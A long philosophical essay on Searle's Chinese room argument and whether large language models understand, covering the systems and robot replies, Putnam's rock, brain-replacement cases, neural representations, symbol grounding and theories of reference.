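Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper, and at first he thought the systems reply was right. He later became one of Searle's main defenders. His defence in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (Harnad, 2001) starts from the Strong AI premise that anything that runs the right program understands Chinese, whatever it is made of. We can't normally look into another mind to check, but Searle can run the program himself and report that he understands no Chinese. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

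Harnad considers the memorized version decisive. He dismisses the idea of a second conscious mind in Searle's head as an *ad hoc* speculation of a kind that could save even creationism. It would be surprising if someone acquired a second mind by memorizing instructions, but nobody has ever memorized a program that can converse like a native speaker, so we have little experience to judge by. The periscope also shows Searle only his own mental states, and the dispute is about whether there are any others. Harnad concedes that the argument is not a proof, though he thinks its conclusion is the only plausible prediction from what we know. He adds that the argument works only if understanding is conscious, since otherwise Searle might understand Chinese without being able to tell.

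The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea of virtual minds by imagining Searle's gym expanded to the size of India. He found it very implausible that the workers' calculations would produce "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that had no effect on their own consciousness. The word "disembodied" is unfair, because the understanding would depend on what the workers did, just as ours depends on what our neurons do. It would still be strange for a mind to arise among millions of people without any of them noticing. A crowd can produce something its members know nothing about, as when speakers change their language over generations without noticing, but a change in a language is not a mind, so the comparison does little to make it seem likely that the workers would produce one.

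Searle's main complaint was that the systems reply begs the question. He saw no reason to think that the system understands Chinese except that it gives the right answers, and he disputes that right answers are enough. He also thought that the reply would apply to too many things. His stomach processes information at some level of description, so it too might count as understanding something. A defender can answer that only the right program produces understanding, and that nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as a conversation.

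Anyone who simply asserts that the system understands begs the question. Copeland agrees, and distances himself from the systems reply for that reason. He claims only that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, and he thinks Schank's program in fact understood nothing. Damper replies that this makes little difference, because one can take the systems reply to mean only that the system *could* understand.

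Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, gives a cautious argument of this kind. He imagines a world much like ours but with an extra law of nature: meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. A man in that world might follow a rulebook and understand nothing, even though a richer system of symbols would produce understanding. Shaffer says that nothing in Searle's story rules out such a world, and that ours may be one. Searle could answer that the extra law would produce the understanding there, whereas according to Strong AI the program is enough by itself. But this answer relies on a general claim about programs that the story of the room was supposed to support.

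The replies therefore show that Searle can't infer from the man's failure to understand Chinese that the system, a part of the man or a virtual mind doesn't understand it either. But they don't show that any of these does understand it. To show that, a defender needs independent evidence or a theory of what understanding is. Searle can still argue that symbol manipulation never produces meaning. If he is right, all of these candidates fail for the same reason.

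### What in a language model would understand

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that the systems reply can't locate understanding within the system because it doesn't define understanding. The paper itself places understanding in the rulebook, and the closest equivalent in a language model is the set of weights. But it is odd to say that someone chatting with a language model is talking to a file of weights, because they seem to be talking to a particular individual.

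In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers tries to identify what a person is talking to when using a language model. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the four candidates Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model (a running copy that need not stay on one machine), and the thread, or continuing conversation.

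The weights do nothing until a computer uses them, just as the rulebook does nothing on a shelf. The same weights can also be used in many conversations at once. In one conversation, a user might say that the customer took his burned hamburger home for the dog, and in another that he threw it at the waiter. If the model were a single believer, it would seem to believe both stories. But its general information about hamburgers and restaurants is in the weights, so it is the same in both conversations.

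The hardware is a worse candidate. According to a description of the podcast episode *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, Chalmers points out that language models run on distributed cloud infrastructure, so the user isn't talking to any single machine. One computer may work on many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between computers from one message to the next. This makes Cole's imaginary case fairly ordinary, since the same hardware can help produce Chinese answers for one user and Korean answers for another without either conversation affecting the other.

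Chalmers argues that in conversations with a language model, we talk to virtual entities, each tied to a conversation's thread of memory. He calls them "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Roughly, something has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has that belief, whether or not it really does. In his abstract for Lehigh University's Selfridge Lecture, he compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Each body then has two streams of memory, much as one model has many conversations.

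The thread is the best candidate for whatever understands a particular story, since the story's details are available only in that conversation. The ability to understand Chinese belongs less clearly to the thread, because every conversation gets it from the same weights. Threads are also hard to count, because a user can go back to an earlier message and ask for a different reply, creating two conversations with the same beginning. Some chat software saves notes from one conversation for use in the next, which makes it hard to say where a thread ends.

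Congdon complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, meaning what experience is like. The theory does omit this, but someone can ask which thing would have the beliefs, if anything did, before deciding whether anything has experiences. Chalmers's answer is conditional in the same way as Cole's.

Another candidate is the character that the model plays. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), recommend thinking of a chat system as playing a part. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the system says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the system names an object that fits its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the system may name a different object that fits them equally well. The character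 claimed to have an object in mind, but the system may not have settled on one. A model could avoid this problem by first writing down its choice in its intermediate reasoning and keeping that text.

Mallory (2023) goes further in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* and argues that our conversations with chatbots are a kind of make-believe. On his view, a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, only a meaning within the fiction, but people can still learn from them. Defenders of virtual minds think a character could be more than a fiction if the process that produces it is complex enough. But a consistent personality is not evidence of a real mind, since characters in novels have consistent personalities too.

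Even if something in a conversation understands, it may not be the character a language model is playing. Suppose a user asks the model to play a small child who doesn't get a joke. To make the child's mistake convincing, the system may have to keep track of the joke's point. If anything understands the joke, it is whatever is playing the child.

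## Whether a running program is only symbol manipulation

Searle's claim that manipulating symbols never produces meaning relies on two premises: programs are syntactic, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Both are easier to believe of a program printed on paper than of a running machine, which is a physical object in which some events cause others.

### Recipes and cakes

Nobody thinks that a program understands Chinese when it isn't running, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can't even add two numbers then. So if Searle means only that a program "by itself" is not a mind, defenders of Strong AI can agree, because their claim is about computers running programs. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, accuses Searle of sliding from programs to the computers that run them. A program is a syntactic object, but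 in a computer that runs it "circuits and voltages push each other around", much as neurons do.

In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers parodied Searle's argument. In substance, the parody runs:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, because a cook who follows a recipe gets a cake, which has properties that the written recipe lacks. A running program might likewise have properties that its text lacks.

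Searle has a good answer to this. A recipe calls for flour and butter, which largely explain why the cake is crumbly, and a cook who followed the same steps with sand would not get a cake. A program doesn't call for any particular material, so its implementations are sure to share only a pattern. Searle can therefore say that the parody leaves out the role of the material, which is what he thinks matters.

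Chalmers replies that some properties depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. He calls these properties "organizational invariants" because they survive any change that preserves the pattern. Digestion is not an organizational invariant, since a stomach whose parts were replaced with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern would not break down food. Chalmers thinks that most mental properties are organizational invariants, apart from those that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowledge. If he is right, a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind, even though a simulated storm is not wet. The definition doesn't establish this, so he argues for it by imagining the gradual replacement of a brain's neurons.

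Margaret Boden made a weaker claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that programs are not pure syntax because they make machines do things, which gives them "a toehold in semantics". An instruction to erase a symbol, for example, makes the machine erase it, whatever anyone takes the symbol to mean. This connects the instruction to the machine's own operations, but it does not connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" to hamburgers.

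### The wall that runs a word processor

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle concluded that he had conceded too much ten years earlier, when he assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that it understands them. He now argued that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. An engineer can let 4 volts stand for 0 and 7 volts for 1, but the reverse would work equally well.

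Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. A manufacturer can make a carburettor out of brass or steel, but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Cognitive scientists had happily said that one could make a computer out of trained pigeons, which Searle thought should have worried them. If something is a computer only because 0s and 1s are assigned to it, he argued, then anything is a computer under some description. By that standard, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in it matched the program's structure. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

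Searle concluded that the claim that the brain is a digital computer is too unclear even to be false. He thought computation was like being a chair: people might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it as one. If he was right, this is a more serious problem for Strong AI than the Chinese room, because running a program would not be a fact about the machine itself that understanding could depend on.

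Hilary Putnam, who had by then turned against the functionalism he helped develop, published a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. In a simple case, a machine alternates between states A and B once a minute. A rock never repeats its exact microscopic state, so in four successive minutes it passes through four different states, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and *r*<sub>4</sub>. If we define *a* as "*r*<sub>1</sub> or *r*<sub>3</sub>" and *b* as "*r*<sub>2</sub> or *r*<sub>4</sub>", the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

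Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers that a system has to do more than match one sequence in order to run a program. When someone presses K, a word processor displays a K, but it would have displayed a J if they had pressed J. A program consists of rules of the form (*S*, *I*) → (*S*′, *O*), which give the next state and the output for each state and input. Chalmers requires a mapping *f* from the physical system to the program such that, for *every* rule,

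$$\text{if } f(s)=S \text{ and } f(i)=I, \text{ then } s \text{ and } i \text{ reliably cause } s' \text{ and } o,$$

where *f*(*s*′) = *S*′ and *f*(*o*) = *O*. The rule for J must hold of the machine even if nobody ever presses J. Putnam's rock fails this test, because he built the mapping from a record of what the rock did, and if a passing lorry had shaken it, it might have done something else. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, adds that by Putnam's logic a list of whole numbers could "implement" any program, with step 1 paired with the number 1 and so on. Such a mapping does no more than list the steps.

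Chalmers admits that a defender of Putnam can partly repair the argument. If the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it, it satisfies the definition for any machine that takes no inputs. If a system also records every input it receives, it satisfies the definition for any program with matching outputs. A system of this kind that always prints 0 would therefore count as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless.

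To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and these parts to affect one another as the program specifies. A program with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible values, has 10<sup>1,000</sup> overall states and at least one rule for each. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would obey all the rules is less than one in

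$$\left(10^{1{,}000}\right)^{10^{1{,}000}}$$

This answers the wall example, and Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably do that. He said such a definition still wouldn't help, because a physical state is computational only if someone interprets it that way. But Chalmers's definition doesn't mention an interpreter, and the causal relations it requires exist whether or not anyone assigns 0s and 1s to them. Searle agrees that people could discover a pattern in a brain that matched a text-editing program. If he won't call that pattern a computation, a defender of Strong AI can drop the word and say that anything with the right causal pattern understands. Searle would need a different argument against that claim, because the fact that symbols depend on their users is not a reason to reject it.

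His new argument is also hard to reconcile with the Chinese room. To extend his conclusion from the man to a computer, Searle has to suppose that both run the same program, but in 1990 he denied that a computer has a program apart from its users' interpretation. He could fairly answer that he was only borrowing his opponents' assumption to refute them, but then he can't use both arguments at once.

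Chalmers's definition also has unresolved problems. It still admits some absurd systems, such as one with three parts that each store a full record of all three at every step. This system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, times as large. No real object is like this, but Chalmers agrees that the definition should exclude it and doesn't know exactly how. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir raises the problem that one physical system can run several complex automata at once. If running the right one is enough for a mind, the system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this result for a computer that runs two AI programs side by side, but it would be harder to accept if the two minds were the same physical events grouped in different ways.

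In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) attacks the requirement about situations that never arise. He argues that over a limited time any open physical system at least matches the trace of one particular run. Tim Maudlin had raised a related worry in 1989. Suppose someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a computer. This changes which program the computer is running, but it is hard to see how it could change what the computer is experiencing, if anything. Chalmers acknowledged that this argument needs its own answer. The worry is less serious for understanding than for experience. A recorded voice that says "no" after a question about the hamburger would have said "no" to any other question, which is a good reason to say the recording doesn't understand the story.

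Even a perfect account of what it takes to run a program would not show that running one produces meaning. Chalmers himself describes showing this as the harder of the two tasks.

### Copying a brain

Searle had already answered the suggestion that the right pattern is the one in the brain. In the "brain simulator reply", the program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions. Searle responded by imagining that the man operates water pipes instead of working with paper. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man follows the program to open the correct valves, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything, and said that the simulation had copied the pattern of firings but not the brain's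 power to produce mental states.

The man's testimony gives Searle less support here than in the original room. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the man is now only helping a physical process along, and Searle has to rely on the intuition that plumbing can't understand. That is very close to Leibniz's intuition about the mill, which Searle could not trust in the case of brains.

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of a brain with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking as before but eventually "stop meaning anything by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version in which Searle operates each artificial neuron by radio from inside the room. When a light goes on, he follows his program and moves some switches, and the artificial neuron in the patient's head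 releases its chemicals at the right moment. With one such neuron, the patient surely still knows what a hamburger is. The surgeons continue until none of the original neurons is left, and the patient says throughout that he feels fine and understands every word. If Searle holds that the patient no longer understands, he would have to say when the understanding stopped.

A follower of Searle doesn't have to name the moment when the patient stops understanding. A man can go bald even though losing any one hair doesn't make him bald, and Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees. It is more awkward for Searle that the patient would lose all understanding without noticing. Chalmers uses the same point in an argument about conscious experience. He imagines a brain circuit and a silicon copy of it, with a switch between them. If silicon made a difference, flipping the switch back and forth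 might change the person's experience from red to blue and back, but the person would never remark on it, because both circuits would affect the rest of the brain in the same way. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the material makes no difference.

The chips guarantee that the patient will report no change, whether or not his experience has changed, so his reports are no better as evidence than the room's fluent answers. Chalmers relies instead on the judgment that nobody could undergo such a change without noticing, and he defines noticing by its effects on the rest of the system, a definition Searle would reject.

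Chalmers then extends the replacement to the Chinese room. Demons replace the neurons, then one demon takes over the work of two, and so on until a single demon is left moving marks on paper. If understanding survives every step, the system on paper understands, and the demon is only what Chalmers calls a "causal facilitator". But the argument would show understanding only in a program with the same causal organization as a brain. Training a language model to predict text does not copy the organization of anyone's brain, so someone could accept the argument and still doubt that a language model understands.

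The "combination reply" puts the brain simulation into the head of a robot that behaves just like a person. Searle thought people would credit such a robot with a mind only until they learned how it worked. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that what happens in a brain looks no more promising. A brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves, so Searle's reasoning would imply that people don't understand either.

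Searle also discussed what he called the "many mansions reply", the idea that engineers will one day build machines with whatever causal processes understanding requires. His only objection was that this changes the subject. Strong AI was interesting because it was a definite claim, that the right program is enough for understanding, and future machines that understand for some other reason would not support that claim.

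### Slowness and intuition

Pipes and slips of paper may seem incapable of understanding partly because they are so slow. The Churchlands made this point with the slowly waved magnet in their "luminous room". A computer that produces 50 tokens a second is about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> times as fast as the man who works out a language model by hand. Probably no one has reliable intuitions about a conversation at his speed.

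Dennett gave speed a larger role. A creature that takes a century to recognize a predator isn't intelligent in any useful sense, so a slow system might lack something that a fast one has, even if both run the same program. He also suspected that people accept Searle's conclusion because they confuse it with a more defensible one, that no digital computer could control quick, intelligent behaviour as well as a brain does. This second claim is a prediction about engineering, so a good enough machine could refute it.

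Maudlin disagreed with Dennett about speed, concluding that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. This seems right for understanding too. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't mean we had never understood anything. Slowness alone therefore gives a defender of Strong AI no reason to say that the computer understands and the room doesn't. The Churchlands' comparison doesn't require this difference, since slow electromagnetic waves are still electromagnetic waves. It requires only that people might fail to recognize very slow understanding.

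Maudlin designed an imaginary computer called Olympia, which works by moving water between buckets, to argue that running a program is not enough for consciousness. If intuitions about slow systems are unreliable, we can't use them to show that such systems do understand, either. Quick, friendly answers from a chat system could just as easily mislead people into thinking that it understands.

### Vectors and the Chinese gym

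In the older programs that Searle had in mind, the program operates on symbols such as ELEPHANT, and the same symbol also stands for elephants. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, calls the basic items that a computation operates on "computational tokens" and the items that stand for something "representations". In a classical program these are the same items. In the networks that interest Chalmers, the computation operates on single units and connections, which stand for nothing by themselves, while a pattern of activity across many units represents an elephant.

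Chalmers thinks that neural networks are less vulnerable to Searle's argument than symbolic programs are. In a symbolic program, the label ELEPHANT is arbitrary, and the program would run just as well with APPLE in its place throughout. In a network, the details of the pattern that represents an elephant matter. Swapping only the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" would make the network go wrong. Similar things also tend to have similar patterns, which helps the network handle new examples. Chalmers therefore suggests a narrower version of Searle's premise, that manipulating basic tokens never gives meaning to *those tokens*. Meaning could still exist at a higher level, as it does in a brain whose individual neurons understand nothing.

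Chalmers also offers the brain as a counterexample to the original premise. The brain follows the laws of physics, which don't refer to meaning, but it has thoughts. Searle would reject this because following a law of nature is not the same as manipulating symbols. In his 1990 address he denied that a nail computes how far to travel into a board when someone hits it.

By Chalmers's test, a language model is closer to his networks than to a classical program, because it does arithmetic on the individual numbers in its vectors, and none of those numbers has to stand for anything. The man with the rulebook, multiplying 2 by 0.5, is working below the level at which the model could represent a hamburger, so he would learn nothing about hamburgers whether or not the model represented them.

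The contrast between networks and classical programs is less sharp than Chalmers makes it, however, because vectors are partly arbitrary too. Suppose that a simple layer multiplies each incoming vector *v* by a table of weights *W*. Someone could rotate all the vectors by the same rotation *R* and adjust the weights to compensate:

$$(W R^{-1})(R v) = W v$$

The numbers that represent "elephant" are now different, but the layer gives exactly the same output. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between vectors, and the adjusted weights preserve what the layer does with them. If the patterns have meaning, it must depend on relations like these. But a classical symbol also has relations to other symbols. In a rich enough program, the links from ELEPHANT to TRUNK and TUSK would make ELEPHANT a poor symbol for apples. Chalmers considers this appeal to relations the most promising reply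 for defenders of classical AI, and it brings their position much closer to his own.

Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, also thought that Searle's argument damaged classical AI but did not rule out thinking machines whose design resembled the physical structure of the brain. This concedes part of Searle's case, because Strong AI is the view that the right program is enough for a mind on any hardware. Language models usually run on ordinary digital chips, so they may not meet Law's condition.

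In *Scientific American* (1990), Searle gave two replies to the appeal to networks. One was that a serial computer can compute anything that a network can. This shows little by itself, because Searle also thinks that a computer could simulate a brain, and he doesn't conclude that brains understand nothing. He has to add that a network, unlike a brain, has nothing relevant to understanding besides the computation. That is reasonable for a language model on ordinary chips, but not obviously for a network built from special physical parts.

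Searle's other reply was the Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers. Copeland thought it made the mistake of reasoning from the parts to the whole even more plainly than the original room did. Chalmers's distinction helps explain why. Each person in the gym handles one unit, and only a pattern spread across the hall, which nobody there can see, could represent a hamburger. Asking the workers what they understand therefore tells us only about the units, which nobody claimed could understand anything.

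It remains unclear what would make the pattern a representation of hamburgers. Searle was asking for meaning that comes from a mind's own resources, which even a brain kept alive in a vat would have, and Chalmers accepted those terms in his 1992 argument. A network's pattern for "hamburger" may be closer to its pattern for "sandwich" than to the one for "taxi", and this may help the network give sensible answers. But the distances alone don't connect the patterns to actual hamburgers, sandwiches or taxis.

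## Whether meaning requires contact with the world

If a program's symbol for "hamburger" has no connection to hamburgers, the obvious remedy is to connect them. Searle had heard this suggestion by 1980 and called it the robot reply. Its defenders imagined putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The robot could find a hamburger, pick it up and detect that it was burned, so they thought it would understand the word even if Schank's program did not.

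Searle pointed out that the robot reply gives up Strong AI, because it says that understanding takes a program plus the right causal relations with the world. He also argued that adding those relations would not produce understanding. He imagined himself in the room, now inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he knows none of this. When a hamburger is in front of the camera, he receives a symbol whose meaning he doesn't know.

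The man's ignorance is no better evidence about the robot than it was about the room. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a different objection in his commentary on Searle's paper. He agreed that running a program is not enough for understanding, but thought that the right causal links between symbols and things might be. In his view, Searle had shown at most that a link passing through a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind. Suppose, for comparison, that a woman tells her brother about a childhood holiday, forgets it completely, and years later hears about it from him. The holiday caused her present belief, but she doesn't remember it. We would conclude that the belief reached her by the wrong causal route, not that memory has nothing to do with causes.

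Fodor did not say which links are the right ones. Philosophers have proposed several answers, with different consequences for language models.

### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, named the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his best-known example, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of symbols it looks up leads only to more symbols, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. To learn what the words mean, the system would have to connect some of the symbols to something other than symbols.

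In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad writes that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognize and handle the things it names. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, because they understand it through words grounded in their own experience. Harnad thinks a language model has no such words to start from, so its output has meaning for its users but not for the model. Unlike Searle, he thinks a robot able to do what people can do in the world would have a chance of meaning what it said.

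Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that words need a connection to things, but doubt that the senses supply it. They distinguish five relations that researchers have called "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
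| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a system's representations to the things they are about. If a system links the word "dog" to a stored image, someone can still ask what makes the image about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "apple" to the look of apples and the movements of picking them. But like a language model, it would have learned only to continue records of other people's contact with the world.

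Harnad replied that he had meant the ability to recognize and handle apples, which a network that only continues recordings doesn't have. This is a fair reply, and it narrows the disagreement to whether the system itself needs that ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people talk about enriched uranium without ever having had contact with it. Harnad can accept this, because these people learned about uranium through other words that they had grounded for themselves. He holds that the chain of explanations must end in the speaker's own abilities, while a widely held theory of reference allows it to end in someone else's.

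### Words that refer through their history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) begins with ants that happen to leave a trail in the sand shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student named Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it.

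Luke has just read the false sentence in a short article, and it is all he has ever heard about Peano. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. It is false, so something else must make the name refer to Peano. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the name refers to Peano because of its history. Luke got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

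Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a language model that trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. The skeptic says the model receives only forms, and forms don't determine what they refer to. But those forms have histories of human use, and Luke's case shows that a speaker's words can refer through such a history even if the speaker is wrong about it. The question is therefore whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle this, but they think a chat system at least looks more like Luke than like the ants.

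They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a chamber where his only sensory contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to exchange messages, and one day he writes the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably agree that he has referred to Peano. Izzy is a harder case for Harnad than a blind person is, but Harnad's view might still account for him. Izzy can see shapes and changes on the screen, and he presumably gets bored or frustrated, so he may have grounded a few words himself, while it isn't clear that a language model has grounded any.

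This theory makes reference easy, which limits what it can show about understanding. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, which they distinguish from whether the model itself refers to anything. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a system can *learn* what words mean. The octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts because A and B used it that way, even though he couldn't pick one out. Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion, if correct, refutes the claim that a model's words are like marks in the sand, but it doesn't show that the octopus has the knowledge Bender and Koller said he lacked.

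### A name for something new

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines bibliotechnism, the view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, for passing on what people have written. The view develops ideas of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. The paper uses the example of a photocopier, which can also produce words that refer. If a page of a biography that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty copier, the copy still refers to him because the original did. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative and contrast it with basic meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce.

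Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism is compatible with language models writing new sentences, despite the apparent conflict. Suppose a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with one drawn at random from its data. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name refers because of its earlier uses, and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. If a program drew every word at random and happened to print the same sentence, Lederman and Mahowald think the individual words would refer but the string as a whole would mean nothing.

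New names for new things are harder to explain. Suppose a language model writes code that draws an unfamiliar pattern of tiles, calls the pattern "Orvette", and later uses that name to explain how to change the pattern's corners. No chain of earlier uses connects the name to the pattern, so if "Orvette" refers to the pattern, the reference seems to start with the model. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can handle such cases only by becoming much more complicated, and that it is simpler to say the model intended to name the pattern. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who thinks that theory might be true should therefore take such names as some evidence that models have intentions.

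A bibliotechnist could reply that computer games have long generated and named planets automatically, and few people think the software intends anything. But the programmers of such a game decided in advance that each name would label a planet, whereas nobody decided in advance that a language model would name tile patterns. The model can also keep using a name such as "Orvette" correctly before any reader adopts it. The bibliotechnist can still consistently say that the name refers to nothing until a reader takes it up, but this implies that the user, who thinks he is learning what "Orvette" refers to, is actually deciding it.

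The last step is to infer that a system really has intentions because attributing them to it usefully explains its behavior. This inference depends on interpretationism, and Searle rejected it even for a robot that behaved just like a person.

### Meaning as a role among other words

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, responds to Bender and Koller with an account of meaning that avoids these questions about reference. In Lederman and Mahowald's summary, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. On this view, understanding "bachelor" largely means connecting it correctly with "unmarried" and "man". This idea is usually called conceptual role semantics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schank's scripts were related to it. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models can use words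 meaningfully without having perceived what the words refer to, because the models capture many relations between words.

The account works well for some words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the meaning of "and" may be only its role in reasoning, in which case a model could learn all of it from text. Other terms have nothing to refer to. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, gives the example of "perpetual motion machine", citing Piantadosi and Hill. People understand the phrase although no such machine exists.

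Borchmann thinks that mastering a word such as "justice" requires only its relations to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words. But Witold Mańczak, the linguist he follows, thought that most words could be defined through other words, while speakers had to take a few as self-evident, like axioms. These are the words that Harnad wants to ground, and calling them axioms does not explain what they mean for a system that has only text.

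Putnam's Twin Earth is the standard objection to the view that a word's role fixes its meaning. On this imaginary planet, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets say the same things about "water" and draw the same conclusions from them. Yet the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so its role can't determine what it refers to.

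The same could happen with language models. If the two planets had produced identical text, identical training would give identical weights, but one model's "water" would refer to H<sub>2</sub>O, if to anything, and the other's to XYZ. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they don't claim that a word's conceptual role determines what it refers to. The people on the two planets seem to understand "water" equally well, and learning chemistry wouldn't teach either group anything about how to use the word.

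Those people also drink water, however, and a text-only model has no contact with either liquid. Its network of relations could fit many things besides liquids. Suppose that the vectors for "red" and "orange" are close together and the one for "green" is farther away. Colours have this arrangement, but so do three towns if two of them are neighbours. In fact, any collection of objects will do if it is large enough. Use a rule *f* to pair each vector with a different object, and define a relation *R*′ among the objects by

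$$R'\big(f(a), f(b)\big) \text{ holds exactly when } a \text{ and } b \text{ are close.}$$

The objects now match the vectors exactly, by definition. Putnam used a similar trick to argue that a rock can run a program. Allowing only natural relations, such as similarity of colour or distance between towns, would not be enough to solve the problem, because the three towns meet that condition too. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a matching structure can help ground a representation only when combined with causes and history.

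### Internal states with a job

*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes these further conditions from theories that philosophers developed for brains. The final version (2026) sets two. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and the state must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Many things carry information without representing anything. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it can't misrepresent fire. A representation can be wrong, and the second condition explains how. Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because they did, so their function is to detect edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform that function and so has misrepresented the scene.

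Language models satisfy the first condition indirectly, if at all. Human writing carries information about its subjects, and training passes some of that information on to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the model as one more link in a chain of testimony.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token concerns only text. A model that writes "Peano" where the training article has "Peano" has predicted perfectly, even though the statement is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training gives the model a task that concerns the world. Some prompts are factual questions with one true answer, and human raters rank several responses to each by criteria that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well with it. Since success now depends partly on the facts, they argue,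 the model acquires the function of stating them correctly, and a false answer is a failure of that function.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that this stage matters so much. He thinks it mainly controls a model's output without greatly changing its internal representations, and notes that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. But a state can gain a new function without changing, as a stone does when someone starts using it as a paperweight. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that states which help the model answer truthfully persist through post-training because they carry useful information.

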